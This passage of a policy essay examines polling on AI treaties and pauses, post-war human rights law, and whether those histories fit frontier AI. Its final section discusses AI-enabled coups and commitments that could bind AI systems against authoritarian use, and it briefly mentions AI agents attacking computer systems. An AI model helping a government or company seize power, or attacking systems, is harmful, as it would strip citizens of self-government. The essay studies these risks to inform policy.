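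None of these questions mentions enforcement. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has asked about enforcing a treaty, but one on weapons. In July and August 2025, it gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. Afterward, 74% supported a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024, according to its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Majorities of 60% to 64% also found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an upper hand.

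The programme had asked about frontier AI more directly in March 2024. Its survey described a proposed agency that would oversee all large-scale AI projects, much as the IAEA oversees nuclear energy, and the 3,610 registered voters surveyed favoured working to create one (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). The survey took place before AI agents had attacked anyone's systems and before an American president had called such an agency a globalist scheme.

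### Opinion in other countries

Pollsters elsewhere have mostly asked about slowing AI down or about trust in regulators. Britain is an exception, though the figures are old. In October 2023, 78% of Britons supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8% opposed it, while 60% supported a treaty to ban AI smarter than humans. YouGov ran the poll for Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, which published the figures in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). The word "watchdog" has positive connotations, and respondents did not have to consider what would happen if the watchdog overruled Parliament.

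The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico in mid-September 2026. Between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian news report. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every country, but were at most a bare majority. A week later, the leaders of Germany, Spain and Canada signed the Call for Control of frontier AI, and those of Britain, France and the United States did not. Public opinion was too similar across the six countries to explain which leaders signed.

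There is much less evidence for India and China, the two most populous countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 89% of Indians did, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Indians who trust their own government may see little need for an outside body. But only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so many were probably expressing confidence in their government generally. Across all 25 countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*.

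The six countries in the Politico survey have about 8% of the world's people, while India and China have more than a third. Nobody yet knows whether a majority of people worldwide wants a binding AI treaty. Support for international cooperation in general seems to be recovering. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026) reports that it rose this year, after several years of decline, in an Ipsos survey of 22,000 people in 31 countries. But people can feel like citizens of the world and still want their own parliament to decide on AI.

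### How far to trust the numbers

American support for halting AI development ranges from 21% to 68%, depending on what other options the pollster offers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports the highest figure, from a September 2026 poll of likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. The poll asked about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The figures for Politico's American sample are in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), and the rest come from the AI Policy Institute and from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

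| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents could choose | For a halt | For the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose the bill | 68% | 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% | 17% no regulation |
| Public First, September | Pause or continue | 48% | 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% | 47% slow down; 19% keep pace or speed up |
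| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% safety measures |

The 63% and the 21% come from the same 1,007 people. Most of them wanted rules and accepted a ban only when the alternative was no rules. Either figure could mislead if quoted on its own, even accurately.

The order of the questions probably also raised support for international standards. Before asking about the standards, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Respondents had also already read several descriptions of cyberattacks and bioweapons. Measuring the effect would require a second sample that saw the questions in a different order.

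Many of the opinions are also weakly held. Jain reports in *NEW POLL* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who rarely think about an issue often take their view from a politician they trust. The AI Policy Institute's respondents answered three months before Trump denounced a globalist scheme, so Republican support for shared standards may have fallen since.

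Support can also fall when people consider the drawbacks. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of Americans in Politico's poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. The question did not mention a treaty that also bound China, though such a treaty would remove much of the risk of falling behind.

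The most serious gap in the polling concerns foreign enforcement. A voter may want a limit on AI training and still object to an international council dictating that limit to Congress. A pollster could ask whether an international body should be able to stop an American company from training a system that Congress has approved. A large majority could say no even though a majority supports working with other countries on shared standards. The autonomous weapons result suggests that Americans do not automatically object to enforcement. But most voters would lose nothing from a ban on those weapons, while a limit on frontier AI might delay a medicine they need.

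### Does American policy follow the majority?

US policy on the pace of AI mostly doesn't reflect majority opinion. Trump promises to encourage the technology, while 77% of respondents told Quinnipiac that American companies should stop or slow down. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

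The government is closer to the public on China. In the Quinnipiac poll, as reported in the Egyptian news article *استطلاع* (El Balad), 69% thought it important that the United States keep competing with China in AI, but 81% wanted safety to take priority over leading the innovation race. Most Americans evidently want both, and their choice between them depends on party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. A president who puts the race first represents many of his own voters, but even among 2024 Trump voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue (40%).

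Voters and the US government differ most clearly on whether safety rules should be compulsory. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to volunteer new models for government review before release. That same month, likely voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and a formal safety review, like the one for new drugs, to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

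Trump's main answer to the summer's AI incidents was the White House accord of 29 September, a pledge he called morally binding. Its outside auditors are supposed to report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The pledge therefore leaves enforcement to the companies. In a Quinnipiac poll published the day after the accord, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

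Insurance Journal, drawing on Reuters, reports that American goals at the G20 meeting largely matched what the biggest AI companies want. That does not establish that the companies wrote the policy, because they do not all want the same thing, and some have asked for more oversight than Trump will accept. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international oversight in the same week that he rejected it. Both companies have also been working with Google DeepMind on a private standards body that they would run themselves, so they may sincerely want common rules but prefer to write them.

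Leading the Future, a group of political committees, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules and has no connection with the polling firm. Some defenders of international bodies argue that such bodies can help a government resist this kind of organised pressure.

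However, the money seems to have had little effect on the midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Spending can still influence legislators who fear becoming the next target, but election results are a poor way to detect that influence.

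Kornbluh, who campaigns for AI regulation, thinks voters made it clear that they wanted government to step in. Polls support her view of what voters want, but Transformer's analysis gives little reason to think they voted on it. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The AP-NORC poll a month earlier found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter who cared about the issue had no obvious way to vote on it. A majority that cares much more about prices than about AI can elect governments that ignore its views on AI for years.

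This weakens Kratsios's claim to speak for the majority, but polls don't give an international body the authority to decide. Americans who want compulsory testing can get it from Congress without a treaty. According to Transformer, strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. A treaty would be harder to get, because Congress can't make a president negotiate one. Even if most Americans wanted a treaty that bound their country, they would probably have to wait for Trump to change his mind or for his successor to take office in January 2029.

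## Was post-war international law meant to restrain majorities or to serve them?

The countermajoritarian objection is about what international bodies do to national majorities. Whether governments created these bodies to restrain majorities is a question for historians. According to the constraint account, governments built post-war international law to restrain both national majorities and national sovereignty. According to the vehicle account, a majority, above all the American one, used international law to spread laws it had already chosen.

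Rubenfeld (2004), in *Unilateralism and Constitutionalism*, defends both accounts, one for Europe and the other for the United States. The essay expands *The Two World Orders*, which he published in The Wilson Quarterly in 2003, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. He wanted to explain why the country that did the most to create the post-war legal order so often refused to be bound by it.

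### One war, two lessons

Rubenfeld thinks the Second World War discredited both nationalism and popular sovereignty, the idea that the will of the people is the highest source of law, for continental Europeans. Hitler and Mussolini had risen to power partly through elections and parliaments, and both were popular. In his account, European elites concluded that they needed law above the nation, controlled by judges, diplomats and experts whom voters couldn't easily influence.

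Americans had won the war as a nation and as a democracy, so they had no reason to distrust nationhood or democracy. In their view, Europeans had mishandled democracy and needed help with it. When the United States promoted the United Nations, human rights treaties, new constitutions for Germany and Japan, and a united Europe, Americans could believe they were giving the world their own law. Less generously, they also wanted to create a stable order where American trade could flow freely and American military power would dominate.

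Rubenfeld argues that the United States championed the new treaties and then stayed out of many of them because it saw international law as American law for other people, which Americans didn't need themselves. He doesn't call this hypocrisy, because Americans sincerely thought that nothing their Bill of Rights allowed could violate human rights. That belief became harder to hold after 1989, when Europeans no longer needed protection from the Soviet Union and increasingly used international law to restrain the United States.

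The European lesson has weaker historical support than Rubenfeld suggests. The Nazis' best result in a free national election was 37% of the vote, in July 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor six months later. Mussolini's Fascists held 35 of the 535 seats in parliament when the king made him prime minister in 1922. Most voters had supported other parties, and conservative leaders let both men take office. The rise of fascism is therefore weaker evidence against majorities than people who cite it tend to assume, though Rubenfeld's argument depends only on Europeans having drawn the lesson, whether or not it was correct.

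### Two ideas of a constitution

The two lessons support different theories of why a constitution should override ordinary laws. In one, which Rubenfeld calls international constitutionalism, rights are universal and get their authority from being right, so it doesn't much matter who writes them down. Foreign experts may even do it better than local politicians, because they aren't involved in local quarrels.

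Under democratic constitutionalism, a constitution has authority because a people gave it to themselves, through a process more demanding than ordinary lawmaking. It can block what today's majority wants, but it does so to uphold commitments that the same nation made and can amend. The judges who interpret it must stay connected to that nation's politics. In the United States, elected politicians choose the judges, and presidents sometimes fight them, as Franklin Roosevelt did when the Supreme Court struck down parts of his New Deal.

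Rubenfeld saw the first theory at work when he joined a Council of Europe committee drafting a constitution for Kosovo. The committee had distinguished lawyers from many countries but no Kosovars. When he asked why, members told him that Kosovars would have mired the work in factional politics, and that a three-day visit had been enough to account for local conditions. He suggested an interim text that would let Kosovars write their own constitution later. The committee refused because constitutions are supposed to be permanent, and its draft was never enacted.

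People who accept international constitutionalism will naturally put international courts above national ones, while those who accept democratic constitutionalism will ask what gives a foreign court any authority at all. They also disagree about whether rights should be the same everywhere. European governments regard the death penalty as a violation of human rights wherever it occurs. Americans, according to Rubenfeld, accept that democracies may differ about rights, and they don't demand that Germany legalise Nazi speech or that England give up its established church.

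He points out that majorities in Britain, France, Germany and Austria supported the death penalty in polls despite laws against it. In France, however, the elected parliament chose abolition before any European treaty required it. Deputies voted for it by 363 to 117 in 1981, a few months after the country had elected François Mitterrand, who had openly opposed executions during his campaign. The European protocol against the death penalty, which opened for signature two years later, made abolition harder for a later parliament to reverse.

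Rubenfeld also rejects the argument that treaties are democratic because elected politicians ratify them. Elected governments approved every treaty that created the European Union, he says, and people still complain about its "democratic deficit". He argues that a people who freely give up self-government have still lost it. Others defend international law as a precondition of democracy. He notes that conservatives make this argument for property and free trade, while the left makes it for human rights and the environment, and that each side can see what is wrong with the other's version. He accepts the argument only for minimal rights to vote and speak.

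Although he calls international law antidemocratic, he would still let the United States sign narrow treaties that create no body to supervise American policy. He likens these to agreeing to pay a car dealer in instalments. A person who does that can still govern himself, he writes, but a person who marries the dealer and submits to a special family court has lost a good deal of that ability. He thinks narrow treaties suit problems where every country wants a result that none can reach alone, including prisoner's dilemmas. He would also be warier of trade tribunals, which American conservatives usually like.

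### Conservatives who had lost elections

Historians have found considerable evidence in Europe for the view that post-war international law was meant to restrain majorities. In *Contesting Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller describes the order that Western Europe built after 1945 as "constrained democracy". Its architects, many of them Christian Democrats, kept elections and parliaments but limited their power through constitutional courts and other unelected institutions, because they distrusted unlimited popular sovereignty. West Germany's constitution forbids amending some of its principles, including democracy. Its Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

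In Müller's account, European integration added outside constraints to these domestic ones. His account supports Rubenfeld's claim that Europeans distrusted majorities, but many of the restraints he describes were national rather than international.

*The Conservative Human Rights Revolution* (Duranti, 2017) examines the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which set up the court that later ruled on British prisoners' votes. The convention's leading advocates included politicians who had just lost power. Labour defeated Winston Churchill's Conservatives in July 1945, and three months later communists and socialists won a majority in the French constituent assembly. Conservatives didn't win a parliamentary majority in either country until 1951. In the meantime, a European court offered them some of the protection they couldn't get from voters.

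The court's supporters wanted protection for different things. British supporters of free markets hoped to hold back the Labour government. French Catholics wanted guarantees for religious education, and some hoped the court would free or retry people convicted of collaborating with the Germans. Duranti writes that all of them thought a democracy under a "tyranny of the majority" was little better than a dictatorship. When their socialist opponents called them anti-democratic, they replied that they were protecting democracy from itself.

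The Convention's text partly reflects these aims. Stephen Sedley, a former appeal judge, writes in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (London Review of Books, 2018) that it contains practically no social or collective rights. The European Movement, a private campaign group whose best-known figure was Churchill, submitted a draft in July 1949 that was essentially the final Convention. A protocol added in 1952 protects private property and parents' right to have their children taught according to their religion.

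This is strong evidence about the people who designed the Convention but weaker evidence about the governments that accepted it, since in Britain the designers were in opposition. The British Conservatives evidently liked the restraint better when another party was in office. They governed from 1951 to 1964 without letting individuals bring cases against Britain under the Convention, and a Labour government allowed such cases in 1966.

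### Which governments wanted a binding court?

Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), asks why any government would agree to a court whose only purpose is to restrain it. He tests three answers against the negotiations of 1949 and 1950. If realists are right that powerful states impose their values on weaker ones, the great powers should have led the campaign for the court. If ideals spread by persuasion, the oldest and most committed democracies should have led it. His own answer is that governments use such a court to lock in democratic rule, which is most useful to a new democracy that fears a return to dictatorship. He therefore expected new democracies to lead and old ones to resist.

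The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that accepting the court costs a government 1, because judges may strike down laws it likes. Suppose also that a dictatorship would cost the country 100 and that the court would cut the chance of one by a quarter. If p is the chance of a dictatorship without the court, joining is worthwhile when:

¼ × p × 100 > 1, which means p > 4%.

A country with a 20% chance of dictatorship gains 5 and should join, while one with a 1% chance gains only 0.25 and should stay out. A dictatorship gains nothing, because it has no democracy to protect.

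Moravcsik counted a government as supporting binding enforcement only if it favoured both letting individuals bring cases against every member and making every member accept the court's jurisdiction. He sorted the countries by how long they had been continuously democratic. A foreign occupation didn't count as a break, but a home-grown dictatorship did, so he treated France as a new democracy because of the Vichy regime.

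| | For binding enforcement | Opposed or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Democratic since some date between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet stable democracies | None | Greece, Turkey |

Even Belgium began on the other side and switched late in the talks. If a democracy's age had made no difference, the chance that the seven supporters among the thirteen democracies would include all six new ones would have been about 1 in 245. Two of the new democracies are doubtful cases, because West Germany took part without a vote and Austria didn't join the Council of Europe until 1956. Without them, the chance is still only about 1 in 66.

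Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Colonial powers split over a binding court, with Britain and the Netherlands opposed and France and Belgium in support. Countries that Germany had invaded also split, as did countries with a strong tradition of parliamentary sovereignty. Moravcsik also found no sign that a great power used threats or payments to get others to agree. The United States took no part in the negotiations, and Britain was trying to weaken the text.

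The debates also fit his explanation. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the French politician who led the campaign in the Council's assembly, named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the main threats to democracy. At the time, the Communists were winning more votes than any other French party. British ministers had no such fear at home, so they saw only the drawbacks. Officials warned in one brief of cases from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told his negotiators to veto a compulsory right of individual petition even if Britain was alone. The final text made both forms of enforcement optional.

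The study's weak point is that a government could favour a binding court for everyone without submitting to one itself. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a later analysis of human rights courts in Europe and the Americas, argues more generally that the decisions Moravcsik and others examined didn't necessarily give an institution real authority. France, which had campaigned for a binding court, didn't ratify the Convention until 1974 or let individuals use it until 1981, so it was still outside the court when an army revolt in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958. Sweden had opposed compulsory petitions, but in 1952 it became the first country to accept petitions voluntarily.

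Lock-in therefore explains what governments wanted in 1950 better than what they did afterwards. Moravcsik accepts part of this. Western European governments strengthened the system as they became more confident in their democracies, the opposite of what we would expect if fear had motivated them. The theory fits Eastern Europe better. A 1994 reform required states to accept individual petitions and the court's jurisdiction, and the first three countries to ratify it were Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia, all recent democracies.

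### Whose hands does lock-in tie?

An elected government that locks in a policy acts for one majority and restrains later ones. How serious the restraint is depends on what it prevents. If Italians in 1950 stop future governments from jailing the opposition, they take an option away from the Italians of 1960 but protect their power to choose everything else. Stopping future governments from nationalising the railways would only settle a policy dispute before later voters could decide it themselves.

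The European Convention on Human Rights mostly protects rights that democracy depends on, including free speech, fair trials and, through its first protocol, free elections. The conservatives Duranti describes wanted it to put more limits on what majorities could decide, but the negotiators gave them only some of those limits. The governments kept the rights they disagreed about least. According to Moravcsik, Social Democrats made sure that property rights wouldn't prevent the state from intervening in the economy, while Christian Democrats protected private choices about family, education and religion.

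Lock-in does not always serve democracy, however. Moravcsik notes that the monarchs of the nineteenth-century Holy Alliance used international commitments to hold back liberalism. He also notes that communist governments in Eastern Europe supported the Warsaw Pact partly because they feared their own people. Mexico's government used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to make its market reforms hard to undo. Anyone who defends a commitment as lock-in therefore also has to defend what it locks in.

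Calling the Convention an act of national majorities also overstates the public's role. Moravcsik reports that the British Parliament didn't debate the issue and the parties didn't mention it in election campaigns. The public elsewhere paid little attention either. Voters had elected the governments that negotiated the Convention, but few can have known they were authorising a court.

Britain's Conservatives helped write the European Convention on Human Rights to restrain Labour, but they could not control whom it would restrain. The London Review of Books review describes a steady stream of cases against Britain after 1966, many of them successful, which increased under Margaret Thatcher's Conservative governments. By the 2010s, Conservative ministers were among the Convention's loudest critics.

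### American law for other countries

If the vehicle account is right, we would expect the United States to promote rules that match its own law and avoid any that would change it. American human rights policy fits this prediction well. Rubenfeld quotes a 1955 State Department circular that said treaties were not to be used to bring about "internal social changes". By 1993 the United States had joined only 6 of the 20 main human rights agreements. It attached reservations, which limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty, and these generally said that the treaty required no change in American law.

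The United States treated international courts similarly. In 1946 the Senate accepted the jurisdiction of the new International Court of Justice, except over domestic matters, and added that the United States would decide which matters were domestic. In 1986 the court ruled that American military operations in Nicaragua were illegal and that the United States owed compensation. The Reagan administration refused to comply. In the 1990s American officials helped draft the treaty for the International Criminal Court, then turned against it when they couldn't get Americans exempted.

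Trade is the main exception. The United States promoted NAFTA and the World Trade Organization and accepted their tribunals. NAFTA let foreign companies claim damages for some regulations that the US Constitution would have allowed without compensation. Rubenfeld regards this as a contradiction in American policy. It is also a problem for his theory, because the United States accepted international law that went beyond its own.

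The content of the law wasn't always American either. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes rights to work, rest, education and medical care. None of these is in the US Constitution, and Latin American governments were among their strongest supporters. The United States also didn't attend the negotiation that led to the European Court of Human Rights, the most effective human rights court in the world.

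The vehicle account also has difficulty with the word "majority", because the Senate's two-thirds rule lets a minority keep the United States out of a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which drew heavily on an American law of 1990, but the convention failed because it needed 66 votes. The United States refused to join a treaty based on its own law, as the vehicle account predicts, even though most senators had voted to join.

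Rubenfeld accepts that southern racism may have helped keep the United States out of the early human rights treaties. Southern states were then preventing most of their Black citizens from voting. Senators from those states who defended American self-government against international law were partly defending the exclusion of Americans who had never had a fair chance to consent to how they were governed.

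### Is the Atlantic the dividing line?

Moravcsik's findings, published before either of Rubenfeld's essays, are the best evidence against a simple contrast between Europe and America. They suggest that the division was between old democracies and new ones. Six of the seven long-established European democracies in the study resisted a binding court, much as the United States did at the UN. In the early 1950s, the American and British governments joined the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran in opposing enforceable commitments in the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. New democracies in Europe, Latin America and Asia wanted enforceable commitments.

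In a 2005 chapter, "The Paradox of U.S. Human Rights Policy", he applied the same approach to the United States. He thought four things explained the country's reluctance better than a special devotion to popular sovereignty did: its power, the stability of its democracy, a well-placed conservative minority, and a political system with many points where a minority can block a treaty. The disability vote fits the last two explanations. American beliefs about self-government may still matter, because they give a treaty's opponents an argument that voters find natural.

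Rubenfeld anticipates some of this. He calls "American" and "European" shorthand, says both theories have supporters on both sides of the Atlantic, and treats England as the European country that least fits his description. But England was not the only exception, since Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands also resisted a binding court in 1950.

Some of the European commitments also pass Rubenfeld's own test for democratic constitutional law. In October 1946, French voters approved a constitution by referendum that accepted limits on sovereignty needed for peace, provided that other countries accepted them too. An elected assembly adopted Italy's constitution, which contains a similar clause, in December 1947 by 453 votes to 62. Both nations had written openness to international authority into the law they gave themselves. They hadn't approved every institution that followed, and Rubenfeld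 could fairly reply that they consented much more clearly to the principle than to the results.

### A majority of states

Both accounts are about Europe and the United States and barely cover the countries that became independent after 1945. The UN had 51 members that year. In 1960 alone, 17 countries joined, 16 of them African, and by the end of 1975 there were 144 members. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, so former colonies and their allies could soon outvote the governments that had designed the organisation.

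In December 1960 the Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination and called for immediate steps towards independence in the remaining colonies. The vote was 89 to 0, and nine countries abstained, including the United States, Britain, France and Portugal. Assembly declarations aren't usually binding, but in 2019 the International Court of Justice treated this one as a statement of customary law when it advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in the 1960s.

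Here a majority of states used international law on behalf of people who had no national government of their own to elect. The law restrained empires, and the main colonial powers abstained, so Western majorities were not the ones spreading it. Rubenfeld objects that many delegates in the Assembly represent autocracies and that giving each state one vote distorts world opinion. That objection is reasonable for most of what the Assembly does, but it is weaker here because colonial rule gave most of the people concerned even less of a say.

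The new majority had less success with economic law. In December 1974 the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which said that governments could nationalise foreign property and settle compensation under their own laws. The vote was 120 to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six.

An arbitrator soon had to decide whether that majority's vote had legal force. Libya had nationalised the property of two American oil companies and relied on the Assembly's resolutions. In 1977 the French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy ruled against Libya. He accepted an Assembly resolution of 1962 as a statement of existing law, because both developing countries and many Western ones had voted for it. He refused to give the 1974 provision the same weight, because the main industrial countries had opposed it and a majority of states, however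 large, could not make law for the countries that rejected it.

Some governments in the global South turned to regional bodies instead. *Trading Sovereignty for Self-Determination*, which looks mainly at the Organization of American States, argues that they saw human rights enforcement by former colonial and imperial powers as one-sided, and strengthened regional enforcement so that they could tell powerful outsiders to leave the matter to the region. If this is right, a government may give real powers to a body it shares with its neighbours because it expects to gain more control over its own affairs, rather than because it fears its own voters or wants to export its laws.

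## Do the post-war accounts hold for frontier AI?

Both accounts of post-war international law depend on conditions that held around 1945. In the constraint account, the main danger came from national majorities or the governments they had put in power, and states had reason to fear their own future governments, usually because of a defeat or a recent dictatorship. In the vehicle account, a leading power wanted other countries to adopt its law and could persuade many of them to do so. Rubenfeld and Moravcsik were explaining constitutions and human rights courts, so applying their work to AI is an inference.

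### Is a national majority the danger?

The designers of the European Convention on Human Rights feared that a government might jail its opponents or close a newspaper, which a court could order it to stop. With frontier AI, however, companies make most of the important decisions. A few firms in a few countries hold the main chokepoints, which Chesterman lists as computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment, and describes as "controlled by a handful of men". Voters did not choose the size of OpenAI's next training run, and polls suggest that most Americans would prefer slower AI development.

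A body that slowed these companies down might therefore give a national majority something it wants. It could still override an elected government, since American voters chose the president who promises not to restrict AI. But people after the war feared majorities that wanted too much from the state, such as nationalised industry or the punishment of a minority, while the complaint about AI is mostly that governments have done too little.

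Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes that complaint in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not the technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws now, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison. If he is right, the remedy is a more assertive state rather than the more restricted one in the constraint account. But his proposal does little about developers beyond the reach of European and American prosecutors.

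International law also has trouble reaching companies directly. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman's earlier article *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that bodies like the UN often oppose letting private firms take part directly. By contrast, companies and four civil society groups signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside governments, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026).

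The constraint account also fits badly with harm that crosses borders. The European Convention lets a British prisoner bring a case against Britain, but if an American AI system disables the computers at a Kenyan woman's hospital, her complaint is against a foreign company and perhaps a foreign government. The *Trail Smelter* case, about fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, is a better precedent for her than the Convention.

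### Leading states without a defeat

Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions need a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that governments can sometimes act quickly without a war, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The AI incidents of summer 2026 alarmed many leaders but did not discredit any system of government. Neither the United States nor China has suffered anything that would make its leaders want a legal authority above their own.

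This fits Moravcsik's theory, which predicts that neither old democracies nor dictatorships will want binding commitments. The theory is less accurate about the governments that do want an AI body. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands all resisted a binding human rights court in 1950, and all three signed the Nordic call for control of frontier AI in September 2026. The signatories Finland's president listed that month include three of the seven old democracies in Moravcsik's study and three of the six new ones.

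That comparison is only suggestive, because all thirteen countries have now been democracies for decades and signing a non-binding statement is much easier than accepting a court. But the signatories also included the leaders of Kazakhstan and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, who were not trying to lock in free elections. Norway's prime minister was worried about what developers might build rather than how Norwegians might vote. He said that warnings from AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to Anews.

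### A government that uses AI to stay in power

The constraint account is much stronger when applied to AI. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. A government with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer people. AI systems could monitor the opposition, run ministries and operate weapons, and they would refuse an unlawful order only if someone had trained them to. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this danger and includes company executives among those who might attempt a coup.

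Today's governments could make a treaty to stop a later government from using AI in this way. This would be the easiest kind of lock-in to defend, because it would protect the power of future majorities to choose their governments. The treaty could also appeal to old democracies, which saw little need for such protection in 1950.

The invented numbers used earlier for the European court can show why. A dictatorship costs a country 100 and joining costs it 1. Let p be the chance of a dictatorship and r the share of that chance that membership removes. Joining is worthwhile when:

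r × p × 100 > 1.

AI could increase a democracy's need for an international court while making the court less effective. Suppose an old democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship, and joining the court would remove a quarter of that risk. Joining would lower the risk by only 0.25 percentage points, too little to justify membership. If AI raised the risk to 6%, joining would lower it by 1.5 points, and the country should join. But the same AI could help a government ignore the court. If joining then removed only a tenth of the risk, the reduction would fall to 0.6 points, and membership would no longer be worthwhile.

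Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why the commitment might fail. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, so extending their argument to a government's own citizens is an inference. They identify two problems:

- **Power shift.** A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a government that AI has made much richer and stronger. If the prize is permanent rule, losing some trade won't deter anyone.
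- **Type shift.** The people in power change, and so do their aims. A sincere promise from this government is poor evidence about the next one, especially once total power is within reach.

Patell and Guest therefore distinguish between raising the penalty for breaking a promise and making the promise difficult or impossible to break. They call the second a "foreclosure guarantee". They discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, as one such measure. A domestic version could require military and police AI systems to refuse orders that cancel an election, and could divide control of the government's largest computers among several institutions. Foreign inspectors could check both. A government could expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn judges, soldiers and voters while they could still resist.

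The Council of Europe's AI convention already contains a weak version of this idea. It requires its parties to have measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and the separation of powers. But its exemptions for defence and national security cover the systems that would most help a government entrench itself.

Membership in such a body would also be a problem. A treaty to slow down frontier AI needs China to join, but a treaty against authoritarian entrenchment would need inspectors whom authoritarian governments did not choose, which suggests a club of democracies like the Council of Europe. One organisation could hardly do both jobs well. The threat may also come from a company, and a treaty that restricted elected officials too tightly could make it harder for them to stop the company's executives.

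The most likely supporters of binding international rules on frontier AI would be politicians who have just lost an election, like the Conservatives who promoted the European Convention on Human Rights. But in the United States the president negotiates treaties, so the opposition would have to persuade the person it wanted to restrain, or wait until it won office and had less to fear.

### Whose law would an AI body spread?

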